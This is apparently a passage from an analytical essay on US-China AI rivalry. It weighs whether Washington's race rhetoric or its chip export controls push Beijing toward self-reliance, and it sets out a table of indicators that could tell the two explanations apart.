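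Washington had also made cooperation harder in practice. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite the exclusion of Chinese institutions from the international network of AI safety institutes and Washington's decision to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. Regular contact between researchers is one of the few ways each side can find out whether the other is racing, so with less contact, a mistaken belief about the other side is more likely to persist.

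### Telling the effects of words from the effects of policy

Race language and policies usually come together, so their effects are hard to separate. The AI Action Plan, for example, contained both a slogan about dominance and proposals for stricter export controls. Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China is a better test because it loosened the controls while the race language continued. If the controls alone had driven China towards self-reliance, Beijing might have welcomed the chips, but it kept limiting purchases.

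One explanation is that the hostile language mattered. Another is that Beijing had learned from the 2022 controls that Washington could cut off its supply at any time. The European reaction to the June 2026 order against Anthropic favours the second explanation. Losing access was enough to make politicians in France and Britain worry, within hours, about relying on American AI, although nobody had described their countries as rivals in a race.

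Future events could separate the explanations more clearly:

| What to look for | If race talk drives China | If capabilities and controls drive China |
|---|---|---|
| When Beijing pools chips or funds an AGI project | Soon after an American speech or strategy | Soon after a much stronger American model or a new cut in chip supply |
| Reasons that Chinese officials give in private | American statements about dominance | Weak Chinese models and a shortage of chips |
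| American leaders soften their language but keep the controls | China's effort eases | China's effort continues |

Chinese officials' private reasons would be the most valuable evidence, because an official might mention an American speech in public only to win an argument. Historians may have to wait decades for documents that reveal them. In the meantime, researchers could ask other Chinese advocates of safety rules whether the Action Plan's first line weakened their position in July 2025 and, if so, which decisions went against them as a result.
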